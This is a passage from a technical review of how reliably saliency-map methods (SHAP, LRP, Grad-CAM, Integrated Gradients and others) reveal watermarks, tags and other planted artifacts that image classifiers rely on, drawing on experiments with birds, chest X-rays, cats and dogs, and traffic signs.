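There is no agreed answer to how much attribution the artifact should get in these models, so the researchers derived one from Shapley values. Let a(·) be the accuracy the model could achieve with only the given features available. The watermark's value is then

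½ × [a(watermark) − a(neither) + a(both) − a(bird)]

For a perfect model, a(watermark) and a(both) are 1, a(neither) is 0.5, and a(bird) is at most r. The watermark's share is its contribution divided by the total gain in accuracy, 0.5, so it is at least 1.5 − r. This minimum is 100% for r = 0.5, 70% for r = 0.8 and 50% for r = 1.

SHAP's share for the watermark fell clearly as r rose, as expected. The plain gradient also followed the predicted range, but only in pictures with the watermark. Neither pattern appeared with the other four manipulations, and whether the two species looked alike made no clear difference. This test is less convincing than the one with random labels, because a share of the credit for accuracy is not obviously the right standard for a map of a single prediction. It also becomes very lenient as r approaches 1, where any share from 50% to 100% passes.

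The opposite test is to add something that carries no information, such as a white border on randomly chosen pictures, and check that the maps do not highlight it. Zhou and colleagues proposed this test for images but ran it on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed the articles ("a" or "the") in one half of each review to match the label and those in the other half to an article chosen at random. They then examined the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's internal summary of the review.

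When the first half carried the signal, the informative articles made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average, while the useless articles made up 3.8% and received 5.9%. But the 15.9% had a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points over 11 training runs, all with accuracy above 97%, so attention could be concentrated on the informative articles after one run and not after another. Attention weights are not saliency maps, so this result does not directly apply to watermarks, but it is a good reason to repeat any such test on several trained models.

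### Three artifacts in chest X-rays

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and kept the original labels. They planted one of three artifacts in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the X-rays with the disease: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the machine can cause, or a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image. To make sure that the artifact mattered, they computed the scores only on images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed it, using up to 100 images for each evaluation.

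The main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the artifact's pixels that are among the map's top 10%. A random map would score about 0.1 and a perfect map would score 1. Another measure, normalized cross-correlation, is how similar an image's map with the artifact is to its map without it. If the artifact changes the prediction, the two maps should differ, so a low value is better.

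They applied five methods to a ResNet-50, including Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of an X-ray to show what would change the diagnosis, and a version of SHAP that scores groups of neighboring pixels. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that makes its own maps. They published the scores as curves and described the results roughly as follows.

| Method | Performance on the planted artifacts |
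|---|---|
| SHAP | Extremely good on the tag, weak on the bright lines |
| Attri-Net | The best balance overall, and the only method to show the bright lines in a form people could interpret |
| LIME, Gifsplanation | Further from the ideal than SHAP and Attri-Net |
| Grad-CAM | Poor |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor, with similar sensitivity whether or not the training data contained the artifact |

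Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding this kind of faulty reliance, which seems to contradict the pessimism of Zhou and colleagues. Much of the difference comes from the measures they use. If a watermark covers 5% of the image and each of its pixels scores five times as high as each pixel elsewhere, its share of the total attribution is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.95), or 21%, far below a target of 100%. But all its pixels are in the top 10%, so its confounder sensitivity is 1, the maximum. Confounder sensitivity is probably closer to what a person would notice in this case, although it doesn't measure how many other things the map highlights. It also penalizes large artifacts, since no map could score above 0.5 if the obstruction covered 20% of the image.

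SHAP was the best method for explaining an existing network in both experiments, but the two teams used different algorithms under that name. Sun and colleagues think theirs did well on the tag because a group of pixels could easily cover the entire tag. That explanation does not apply to a version of SHAP that uses pixel-level gradients.

The results at the lowest and highest levels of contamination are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues expect an ideal method to have a sensitivity of zero when no training image had the artifact. But they scored only images whose prediction changed with the artifact, so the artifact affected the model's output on those images even if it never appeared in training. Highlighting it might therefore be correct, which makes the flat scores of guided backpropagation weaker evidence of false alarms than they appear. At 100% contamination, some results are missing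 because no image's prediction changed. This is surprising, since a model that had learned to use the artifact should change its prediction when the artifact is removed.

These tests also used artifacts that the researchers knew about. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which includes experiments with hospital tags, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about using saliency maps when the practitioner doesn't know what the artifact is.

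### A classifier that draws its own map

Attri-Net's good results need some caution, because all three authors of *Right for the Wrong Reason* helped to develop it. Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, describe how it works. A generator network takes an X-ray x and draws a map M(x) of the changes that would make it look healthy, so that x + M(x) resembles an X-ray without the disease. During training, a second network tries to distinguish these altered X-rays from real ones without the disease, which pushes the generator to make realistic changes. A linear classifier then predicts the disease from a coarse version of the map:

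probability of disease = σ(Σ wᵢⱼ × mᵢⱼ)

Here mᵢⱼ is the map's average over a block of 32 by 32 pixels, wᵢⱼ is a learned weight, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

The classifier receives only the map, so the map contains everything the classifier uses. This is an advantage over methods that approximate an already trained network. But the map may not show where the information came from. The generator takes the entire X-ray as input, so it could detect a tag in the corner and respond by drawing larger changes over the heart.

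In a later test, the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to half of the CheXpert X-rays with cardiomegaly. They examined the average map that Attri-Net learns for the disease, instead of maps of individual X-rays. The text was legible in this map. Its confounder sensitivity was 0.747, meaning that about three quarters of the tag's pixels were among the map's top 10%. A fainter version appeared in the average map for edema (fluid in the lungs), although the researchers had not tied the tag to edema. They attribute this to a correlation between the two conditions. Someone who saw only the edema map might have discovered the tag, but would have linked it to the wrong diagnosis.

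Retraining Attri-Net with a penalty for drawing outside the center of the image reduced the sensitivity to 0.002. This shows that the penalty largely stopped the map from highlighting the tag. It is weaker evidence that the model stopped using the tag, since the generator could still detect it and draw its response in the center. An intervention test on the tag would have shown whether the model still used it.

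That test included only Attri-Net because the researchers considered the other methods unable to explain a model as a whole. Averaging ordinary saliency maps, as Bach and colleagues did with the horse pictures, would have allowed at least a rough comparison. Attri-Net's maps also explain only Attri-Net, so a hospital that already has a ResNet would have to replace it to use them. The loss of accuracy might be small. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a model ranks patients with a disease above those without it. On CheXpert, it was 0.873 for Attri-Net and 0.875 for ResNet-50, but Attri-Net's fell to 0.848 with the penalty for highlighting the wrong place.

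### Text, blur and color

Both sets of experiments suggest that saliency maps work best on small marks with clear boundaries. In the bird pictures, SHAP showed sensible trends for the watermark but not for blur, brightness, hue or noise. In the X-rays, SHAP detected the tag much more easily than the bright lines.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. To detect that someone has darkened the center of a photograph, a model has to estimate how bright the center would otherwise be, partly from the surrounding pixels. These pixels act as suppressors, like the corner in the glare example, so giving them some attribution would be correct, but the 100% target would count it as an error. The target is fairer for watermarks, which a model can recognize with much less help from the surrounding pixels.

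Even a perfect map might not expose a model's reliance on a change in brightness or blur, or on differences in contrast between hospitals' X-rays. If a model relied on the darkened center, a correct map would highlight the center, where the bird usually is. If it relied on blur, a correct map would highlight the background, which would suggest that the model relies on habitat, so the reader would be right to worry but would look for the wrong cause. A map that highlights legible text in a corner is much harder to misread.

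Some shortcuts have no visible form. In MIT News, Serena Booth, one of the researchers behind the bird experiment, gives image resolution as an example. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) study a related case, where a model that diagnoses disease from scans uses signs of the patient's sex that people cannot see. They compare average maps from several models instead of asking a person to recognize the shortcut, and report that this can distinguish shortcuts with a definite location from diffuse ones. However, they used existing attributes such as sex, not planted artifacts.

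### Vision transformers

The bird and X-ray experiments used convolutional networks. So did *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with planted triggers of varying visibility. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which split an image into patches and combine information across all of them through a mechanism called attention.

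*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including both convolutional networks and transformers, and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. Of the six earlier benchmarks it lists, only one covered both kinds of network, and that one used synthetic pictures. Grad-CAM's ranking, for example, might change because the method relies on the last grid of features leading directly to the class score, whereas the original vision transformer computes that score from a separate token that has no position in the image.

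A comparison on chest X-rays supports this concern. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. For a convolutional network, Grad-CAM's scores on this measure correlated with SHAP's at 0.66 to 0.79. For a vision transformer, Grad-CAM's scores correlated with those of LIME and SHAP at only 0.08 to 0.22, while LIME's and SHAP's correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62. Someone using Grad-CAM on a transformer would therefore get a very different picture from someone using LIME or SHAP, though the agreement between those two does not prove that they are right.

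Two studies look for artifacts in transformers more directly. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method that found watermarks and other recurring artifacts, but the study had no ground truth about which artifacts the models used. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head, one of 144 in their network, that focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images.

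Muhumuza and Kalenzi then switched the head off in a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% of the others. Switching off three such heads changed it for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. A simpler explanation is that the diagnosis hardly depends on the text. The head already behaved this way in a network trained only on ordinary photographs, so it cannot have learned from X-rays that the text predicts disease. An intervention test that measured the diagnosis, rather than the attention, would help distinguish the two explanations.

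None of these transformer studies planted an artifact that the model had to use. The relabeling method could be applied to transformers without changes, because it alters only the pictures and their labels. Zhou and colleagues recommend that every project train a model that must use a known artifact, and check that the chosen saliency method highlights it before applying the method to the real model. This check is especially worthwhile for teams that plan to use Grad-CAM on transformers, because it behaves so differently on them.

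## When only some of the training images carry the watermark

In the experiments with random labels, every positive picture had a watermark, but real artifacts usually appear in only some of a class's pictures. Only about a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horse pictures have the tag. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) reports that 90 of ImageNet's 1,300 training pictures of Granny Smith apples have a watermark, and that 53 of those marks come from iStockphoto, a stock photo agency. The iStockphoto mark is in only 4% of the class's pictures, but adding it to test pictures made a classifier mistake more of them for Granny Smiths. The researchers noticed this without saliency maps, when they altered pictures to raise the classifier's "Granny Smith" score and the alterations produced text.

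### Watermarks on all, half or none of the cats

In a December 2022 Google PAIR article on watermarked cats, Astrid Bertrand, Adam Pearce and Nithum Thain compared three cat-or-dog classifiers, trained with watermarks on 0%, 50% and 100% of the cat pictures. They tested each classifier on cats and dogs, with and without the watermark.

They computed squared-gradient maps and drew the smallest rectangle containing the watermark. They then counted how many of the highest 0.5% of values in each map fell inside the rectangle. They used such a small fraction because most gradient values were very close to zero.

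| Training cats with the mark | Test dogs with the mark | Test cats without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nearly all correct | All correct |
| 50% | On the misclassified dogs, most of the brightest pixels were in the rectangle | Many misclassified as dogs, but very few maps highlighted the corner |
| 100% | Misclassified as cats, with most of the brightest pixels in the rectangle | Misclassified as dogs, with the corner a little less clear and missing from a few maps |

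At 50%, the maps that exposed the watermark were of watermarked dogs, which a real team probably wouldn't have. If only the cats in a collection have watermarks, a test set from that collection contains no watermarked dogs, so the researchers had to make them. A team that examined its model's mistakes would find unmarked cats instead, and the maps of those cats seldom showed anything wrong. The team could also examine watermarked cats that the model classifies correctly, but it would have less reason to.

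Bertrand and colleagues caution that the 50% model uses both the animal and the watermark, and may need only one of them for a given picture. It may therefore mistake an unmarked cat for a dog because it learned to recognize cats poorly, not because the watermark is missing. If so, a map that doesn't highlight the watermark's usual corner is correct.

Adding the watermark to one of these cat images would help identify the problem. If the score barely changes, the missing watermark was not the cause. A large change would show that the model relies on the watermark, but the model may also have learned to recognize cats poorly because the watermark already identified half of them. Training another model on only the unmarked cats and checking whether it makes the same mistakes would help settle this.

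The article doesn't give the network's architecture or the number of training pictures, and it doesn't report repeating the training. A second 50% model might rely on the watermark more or less than the first. The results may also not carry over to other artifacts. Another model in the article relied on the animal's color, but its maps highlighted the face and body, which would reassure most readers.

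### How much the mark helps the model

Part of the decline at 50% is unrelated to the quality of the maps. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a share p of the cats and none of the dogs have a watermark. A model that uses only the watermark does best by answering "cat" when it is present and "dog" when it is absent. It gets all the dogs and a share p of the cats right, so its accuracy is (1 + p)/2. When the watermark is absent, the probability that the animal is a cat is (1 − p)/(2 − p).

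| Cats with the mark | Accuracy from the mark alone | Probability of "cat" if the mark is there | Probability of "cat" if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 75% | 100% | 33% |
| 10% | 55% | 100% | 47% |

At 50% or 10%, a model must also use the animal to do well, so a correct map should highlight both the animal and the watermark. The X-ray experiments are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues found that their classifiers ranked patients better as the share of contaminated images rose, and almost perfectly at 100%.

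The last two columns may also explain much of the Google PAIR result. A watermark always indicates a cat, but a missing watermark becomes weaker evidence of a dog as the share of cat images with the watermark falls. A model that learned these probabilities would react strongly to a watermark on a dog image and only mildly to its absence on a cat image. Some of the dark corners on the unmarked cats may therefore be accurate.

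This asymmetry arises because no dog has the mark. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a dataset with watermarks on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In that dataset, an image with the mark is 80% likely to be a dog and an image without it is 80% likely to be a cat, so the mark's presence and absence are equally useful for predicting the class.

These probabilities measure how informative the watermark is, but a network may rely on it more or less than they justify. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In one experiment, every picture had a circle and a square, and the color of each was a clue to the class. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on its color more than an optimal classifier would, even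 if the square's color was the better clue. In tests on simpler data, deeper networks had a stronger bias toward the more available feature.

By that measure, a small corner logo is at a disadvantage against a cat that fills the picture, although its constant shape helps. The share of training images that carry the watermark may also affect availability. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that shortcuts had higher measured availability when they correlated more strongly with the true label.

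Networks can learn even an extremely rare artifact. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a pattern to a few training images from one class in each of three standard datasets, all with at least 50,000 images. They then ran an intervention test, counting the test images whose predicted probability of belonging to that class rose noticeably when the pattern was added. When the pattern was strong random noise over the whole image, as few as one to three marked training images raised the count significantly.

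Small, localized patterns generally had weaker effects. A faint watermark across the whole image may therefore be easier to learn than a logo in the corner, although noise only roughly approximates a watermark. Accuracy on unmarked images hardly changed.

Most real cases probably lie between these extremes. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes a network that reacts to a watermark when it recognizes safes. The researchers switched off the 20 most relevant of the internal filters that respond to the watermark and found that these filters helped the network recognize safes but were not decisive, because it also used other features. An accurate map of a watermarked safe should therefore highlight both the safe and the watermark, and someone could easily conclude from it that nothing is wrong with the network.

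### How many of the inspected images have the mark

Even a perfect saliency map can't highlight a watermark in an image that the inspector never looks at. If a fraction q of the images have the mark and someone inspects n of them at random, the chance that none of them has it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of the training images carry the watermark, an inspector who views saliency maps for 50 randomly chosen images has about a 61% chance of seeing no marked image. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the inspector would need 299 maps. If 20% of the images carry the watermark, 14 maps would be enough.

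The horse tag was therefore fairly easy to find. With tags on 15 to 20% of the horse pictures, there is an 80 to 89% chance that at least one of ten random horse maps will come from a tagged picture. The iStockphoto mark is harder to find, since there is a 43% chance that none of 20 random pictures from the Granny Smith training set has it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses an even rarer artifact as a test case, a timestamp added to 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin images. Someone who inspected 50 melanoma maps would probably not see a timestamp.

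The calculation assumes that every map of a marked image shows the mark and that the inspector always notices it. If this happens only half the time, the 61% rises to 78%. The inspector should also sample within each class, because one per cent of the melanoma pictures is a much smaller fraction of the whole collection.

Rare marks can still matter, because the share of marked images in the training data may be very different from the share among the images the model is later used on. For example, a timestamp might appear on only 1% of one class's training images, but if a clinic's camera prints it on every picture, it could affect every patient at that clinic.

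### A watermark that is missing

An inspector who sees only unmarked images might still hope that the maps highlight the place where the watermark would be. Whether they do depends heavily on the method. Consider a model that computes the score for "cat" as

f = 2a + 3w

where a measures how much the animal looks like a cat, and w is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if there isn't. Adding the watermark always raises the score by 3, so the model relies on it to the same degree in every image. Attribution methods nevertheless give w very different scores.

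| Method | Score for w, mark present | Score for w, mark missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient × (input − 0.5) | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Gradient × input gives a missing watermark a score of zero, as it does a black pixel. With a baseline of 0.5, the missing watermark sensibly gets a negative score for "cat", but a display that shows only positive scores would hide it.

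SHAP with independent features measures departures from the average image, so its baseline is the average value of w. With equal classes, this average is 0.5 if all the cats have the mark. If half of them do, it is 0.25, and the scores become +2.25 for a visible mark and −0.75 for a missing one. If a tenth of them do, it is 0.05, and the scores become +2.85 and −0.15. The model hasn't changed, but the score for a missing mark is now about a twentieth the size of the score for a visible one, because the average image has hardly any watermark.

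The gradient row seems to contradict the Google PAIR demonstration, which used squared gradients and found that most maps of unmarked cats left the corner dark at 50%. The likely reason is that real networks are not linear. Suppose that s measures how closely the corner resembles the watermark, from 0 to 1, and that the network replaces 3w with

6 × max(0, s − 0.5)

A full watermark still adds 3 to the score. The gradient with respect to s is 6 when the watermark is present but zero when the corner is empty, because a tiny change to an empty corner leaves s well below 0.5. Nobody has shown that the 50% model worked this way, but detectors built from ReLU units can easily behave like this.

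Grad-CAM has the same difficulty. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep training images. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. For one such image, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep. Bacha and George consider this unsurprising, since the square was not in the image.

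Their solution is to compute the map on a training picture instead. The method first looks for training pictures that influenced the prediction. For each one, it calculates how the network's weights would need to change to reduce the error on that picture, and does the same for the test picture. Learning from the training picture helps with the test picture if the two changes point in similar directions, and hurts if they point in opposite directions. The method then takes the gradient of this similarity with respect to the training picture's pixels to map which parts of the picture influenced the prediction.

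For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. An inspector can recognize a red square much more easily than a bright patch over an empty corner. But the method requires access to the training data, which people who buy or download a model often don't have.

### Experiments that vary the share

Bacha and George also tested their method with 17 different shares of the dog images marked, between 0 and 100%. For each share, they put a colored square on that portion of the dogs and trained a small network on dogs, ships and automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. They then measured the network's accuracy on ships with the square and on dogs without it.

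As the share rose, the network soon began to mistake ships with the square for dogs, but it still recognized dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one. The table of probabilities shows the same asymmetry, where the mark is strong evidence at any share but its absence becomes strong evidence only near 100%.

As the share of training images with the square rose, more of the brightest pixels in the training-picture maps fell inside the square. This supports the idea that an artifact becomes easier to see as the model relies on it more, but it doesn't establish that ordinary saliency maps behave the same way. The measurement used only five test ships at each share, with ten training pictures for each ship. The researchers also marked the test ships themselves, which someone who didn't know about the square couldn't have done.

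In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) compared training sets of traffic signs in which they had added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs. Their classifier, ProtoPNet, compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are typical patches learned from the training images. It had ten prototypes for each class.

When every training stop sign had the square, the network recognized only 6.5% of the stop signs without it. It recognized 94.6% of them when half the training stop signs had the square, and 95.8% when a fifth did. In all three cases, it recognized virtually all the stop signs with the square. This suggests that the network needed the square much less when only half the training stop signs had it, but the test covers only stop signs. Adding the square to speed limit signs would have been more informative, because Bacha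 and George's network first went wrong on those.

ProtoPNet produces its own heatmaps by stretching a coarse grid over the image, much as Grad-CAM does. At 50%, two of the ten prototypes appeared from these heatmaps to have learned the square. After the researchers removed both, the network still recognized every stop sign that carried the square.

The researchers therefore developed prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which uses LRP rules to trace each prototype's score back to the pixels. On a stop sign with the square, PRP maps suggested that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some extent, although two of them also responded strongly to random noise. On PASCAL VOC horses, PRP also found a prototype for the copyright tag and others for the horse's mouth, its legs and the rider.

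Gautam and colleagues tested whether maps could separate marked from unmarked training pictures automatically by sorting the stop signs into two clusters. They used SpRAy, the procedure from the horse and ImageNet studies, and five algorithms that treat the ten PRP maps of a picture as different views of it. They scored the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of marked pictures that end up in the artifact cluster with the share of that cluster that is marked. They also tried a backdoor, putting the square on 15% of the stop signs and labeling those signs as speed limits.

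| Stop signs with the square | SpRAy, LRP maps | SpRAy, PRP maps | Five multi-view algorithms, PRP maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, correct labels | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 20%, correct labels | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.61 to 0.95 |
| 15%, labeled as speed limits | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.57 to 0.98 |

SpRAy's scores fall sharply when the share of watermarked images drops from 50% to 20%. However, SpRAy on PRP maps had already failed at 50%, where it scored 0.68. Putting every image in the artifact cluster would have scored 0.67.

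The 0.45 for LRP maps is the more useful result. Together with the reported accuracy of 64.7%, it implies that the cluster contained about 29% of the marked pictures and almost no unmarked ones. The cluster would be a poor tool for cleaning a dataset, but someone looking through it would immediately see the yellow square. At 20%, the same calculation implies that marked pictures were rarer in the cluster than in the class as a whole, so the cluster would not have helped.

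Four of the five multi-view algorithms still worked well at 20%, scoring at least 0.86. The maps therefore still contained the information, but SpRAy failed to extract it. The researchers helped these algorithms by asking for two clusters, since they knew there was exactly one artifact to find.

The backdoor result helps most in explaining why detection gets harder. Only 15% of the stop signs had the square, fewer than in the 20% experiment, but SpRAy on LRP maps scored 0.91, so rarity alone can't explain its failure at 20%. The main difference is that a network needs the square to tell that a stop sign should count as a speed limit, but not to recognize a correctly labeled stop sign. Gautam and colleagues also point out that the LRP maps of the backdoor pictures contain negative relevance from the stop sign itself, which makes them easier to separate from the maps of ordinary speed limit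 signs.

Anders and colleagues made a similar comparison using the network's internal activity instead of saliency maps. They put a small grey patch on 25% of the airplanes in one version of CIFAR-10. In another, they created a backdoor by putting the patch on 10% of the pictures and relabeling those as airplanes. They present the correctly labeled airplanes as the harder case to detect, even though the patch was on a quarter of the class. Watermarks that get into a dataset by accident are usually on correctly labeled pictures, so good results on backdoors probably overstate how well a method would find them.

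## Maps that highlight a watermark the model does not rely on

A saliency map that highlights the watermark on a picture of a cat is evidence that the model uses the watermark only if the map would look different for a model that never learned to use it. To check this, one could train such a model and compute its map for the same picture. Few studies in which saliency maps exposed a real watermark included this control. In the horse study, LRP mostly did not highlight the tag for a deep network that hardly depended on it. This is encouraging, but that network had a completely different design from the classifier that relied on the tag.

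An invented example shows why the control matters. Suppose one model in ten relies on the watermark in its pictures, and saliency maps highlight the watermark for 95% of those models. If the maps also highlight it for 20% of the other models, a highlighted watermark raises the probability of reliance from 10% to about 35%. If they highlight it for 90% of the other models, the probability rises only to 10.5%. Experiments that include only models known to use the watermark can't show which of these situations holds.

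### Networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran an extreme version of this control. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the input. After each step they computed new saliency maps and compared them with the originals. By the end none of the trained weights remained, so a map that still looked the same could not have depended on what the network had learned.

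Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers destroyed parts of the network, but guided backpropagation maps stayed the same however much was destroyed. Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply Grad-CAM maps by guided backpropagation maps, also stayed the same.

The results for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the researchers kept the sign of each score. When they ignored it, the ranking of pixels by importance stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized several blocks. When they kept it, the similarity fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, so even random gradients leave traces of the picture in the map. Someone looking at an unsigned map could easily think that the network still recognized the bird.

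In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of small image collections and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Their Integrated Gradients maps still showed recognizable handwritten digits, and an analyst could have mistaken these maps for those of a working classifier.

The researchers also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. Some maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, looked strikingly similar to that output.

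They explain part of the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

Σ aₕwₕ

The sum runs over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel. The weight wₕ falls on the pixel when the filter is at position h, and aₕ is 1 if the ReLU there is active and 0 otherwise. Over a plain patch of sky, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a letter, some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The letters of a watermark can therefore appear on the map even if the filter's weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

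Researchers still use the randomization test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new transformer called HiT, whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomized its layers. They take this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test doesn't show that. A method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding shortcuts, but passing is only weak evidence that a method can find them, because a network with random weights differs from a trained one in far more than its use of a watermark. A method's maps could change completely between those two networks and still look alike for two trained networks, only one of which uses the watermark.

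### One watermark, three training sets

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira, Wilming and Haufe compared trained networks. They built three versions of the same dataset from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent logo with some text near the top. In the balanced version, half of each class had it, and in the clean version no picture did.

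For each version, they split the pictures into training and test sets in five ways and trained five networks on each split, giving 25 networks per version. All were ordinary convolutional networks with three convolutional layers.

They first checked that the confounded networks used the watermark. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing scores 0.5.

| Training pictures | Confounded test set | Balanced test set | Test set with no marks |
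|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark still indicated a dog, and fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Without watermarks they scored above 0.79, presumably because nothing misled them and they could still use the animals. The balanced networks scored about the same on all three test sets, so the watermark didn't push their answers towards either class.

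The researchers then made a marked and an unmarked copy of every test picture and computed maps with Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. For each map, they calculated

relative importance = average |score| of the watermark's pixels / average |score| of all pixels

A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels are, on average, as bright on the map as the average pixel. The watermark covers 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a value of 2 means about 24% of the total importance falls on it. For an unmarked picture, the calculation uses the pixels where the watermark would be.

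If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, the value should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. These are the averages for the dog pictures. The last two rows don't involve a network, so they are the same for every training set.

| Method | Marked dogs, confounded networks | Marked dogs, balanced networks | Marked dogs, clean networks | Unmarked dogs, confounded networks |
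|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.11 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.15 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 1.00 |
| Edge detector | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| The picture's own pixel values | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

For most methods, the watermark's area scored around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of what the network had learned. Someone who saw only one map of a watermarked dog would therefore have little chance of telling which training set the network came from. The edge detector, which is not trained to recognize cats or dogs, scored about as high as most of the methods did for the balanced networks.

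Across all three training sets, whether the test image had a watermark explained between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in relative importance. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained at most 3%. Results were similar when the researchers placed the watermark at random positions.

Looking at many maps together didn't help. For each method and training set, the researchers calculated the pattern that accounted for the most variation among the maps of all marked test pictures. The watermark was clearly visible in all of these patterns. Averaging over many pictures, as Bach and colleagues did for horses, removes the peculiarities of single pictures but not a false alarm that occurs in all of them.

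The result for the unmarked pictures also differs from that of the Google PAIR demonstration, where squared gradients usually highlighted the empty corner for the model trained with the watermark on every cat picture.

### Networks that had never seen the watermark

The clean networks, which were trained without the watermark, have the highest values in the table. Someone using these maps to judge which of the three networks relied most on the watermark would wrongly pick the clean ones.

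However, some of that importance may be real. The clean networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked pictures to 0.85 on the confounded test set, so the watermark affected their predictions. The drop was larger on the confounded set, where most of the marked pictures are dogs, than on the balanced set, which suggests that the watermark pushed the networks towards "cat". If it had only made the animals harder to see, the two sets should have been about equally difficult. In that sense, the clean networks relied on the watermark to some extent, but they couldn't have learned this as a shortcut because their training data contained no marked pictures.

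The balanced networks are therefore a better test of false alarms. Their AUROC was stable, although the watermark could still have changed individual scores, for example if the networks used it as a suppressor. The researchers had marked and unmarked copies of every test picture, so they could have measured how much each prediction changed and checked whether the maps were brighter when the change was larger. This would have tested the maps against the networks' reliance on the watermark rather than against the training set.

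### Bright pixels and sharp edges

A pale watermark differs from its surroundings because its pixels have high values and its letters have sharp edges. To separate these two properties, Clark and colleagues reversed the color encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest, and trained new networks. The pictures contain the same information in either encoding, and the networks classified them about equally well. The confounded networks again did worse on balanced pictures, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.92.

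The effect reversed in many of the maps. Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent, as did Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance, as did the edge detector.

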